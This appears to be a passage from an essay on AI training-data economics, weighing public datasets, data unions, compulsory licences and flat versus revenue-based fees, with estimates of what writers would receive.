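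The main objection to public datasets is that frontier labs could use them too, and would have far more computing power to train on them. The datasets would let university groups do work they can't do now, but might not narrow the gap with those labs. The money paid for them would also go only to the people hired to make them, not to the writers whose text developers have already used.

Collective bargaining is meant to get those writers a better price. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe early "data unions", which negotiate for many people at once, much as the journalists' union did at *Le Monde*. But a buyer can go to people outside the group, as with a boycott by accountants. Journalists at one newspaper have more bargaining power because nobody else can sell its archive.

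A compulsory licence would let any developer use a work without permission if it paid a fee set by law. A similar American rule already lets musicians record their own versions of released songs for a fixed fee. A newcomer would get the same terms as a frontier lab and wouldn't need to negotiate with thousands of publishers. The main objection is that owners would lose the right to refuse. That may be tolerable for a published book, but not for private messages, which a quarter of the participants in the Facebook experiment would not sell for less than $10,000.

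A higher fee would pay creators more but make it harder for new developers to enter the market. At $750 per million tokens, the market rate that Defined.ai's chief executive quoted, 15 trillion tokens would cost $11.3 billion. That is more than Anthropic spent on research and development in half a year, and no small lab could pay it. A high flat fee would therefore protect the largest developers from competition. It would also make distillation more attractive, because a developer that trained on another model's answers would pay the original writers nothing.

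A fee based on revenue would be easier on newcomers. Rhodium puts the annual recurring revenue of all Chinese AI models at $10.7 billion, roughly a tenth of the combined revenue OpenAI and Anthropic report. A 1% fee would raise about $1.1 billion a year from the two American companies and $107 million from the Chinese ones, while a university group with no revenue would pay nothing.

But writers would get very little. The American companies' $1.1 billion, divided equally over the 60 to 100 trillion distinct tokens of usable public text, comes to $11 to $18 per million tokens. The author of a 90,000-word novel would receive between $1.30 and $2.10 a year, and a 10% fee would raise that only to between $13 and $21. Paying more for books than for forum posts would help novelists, but somebody would have to set the rate for each kind of writing.
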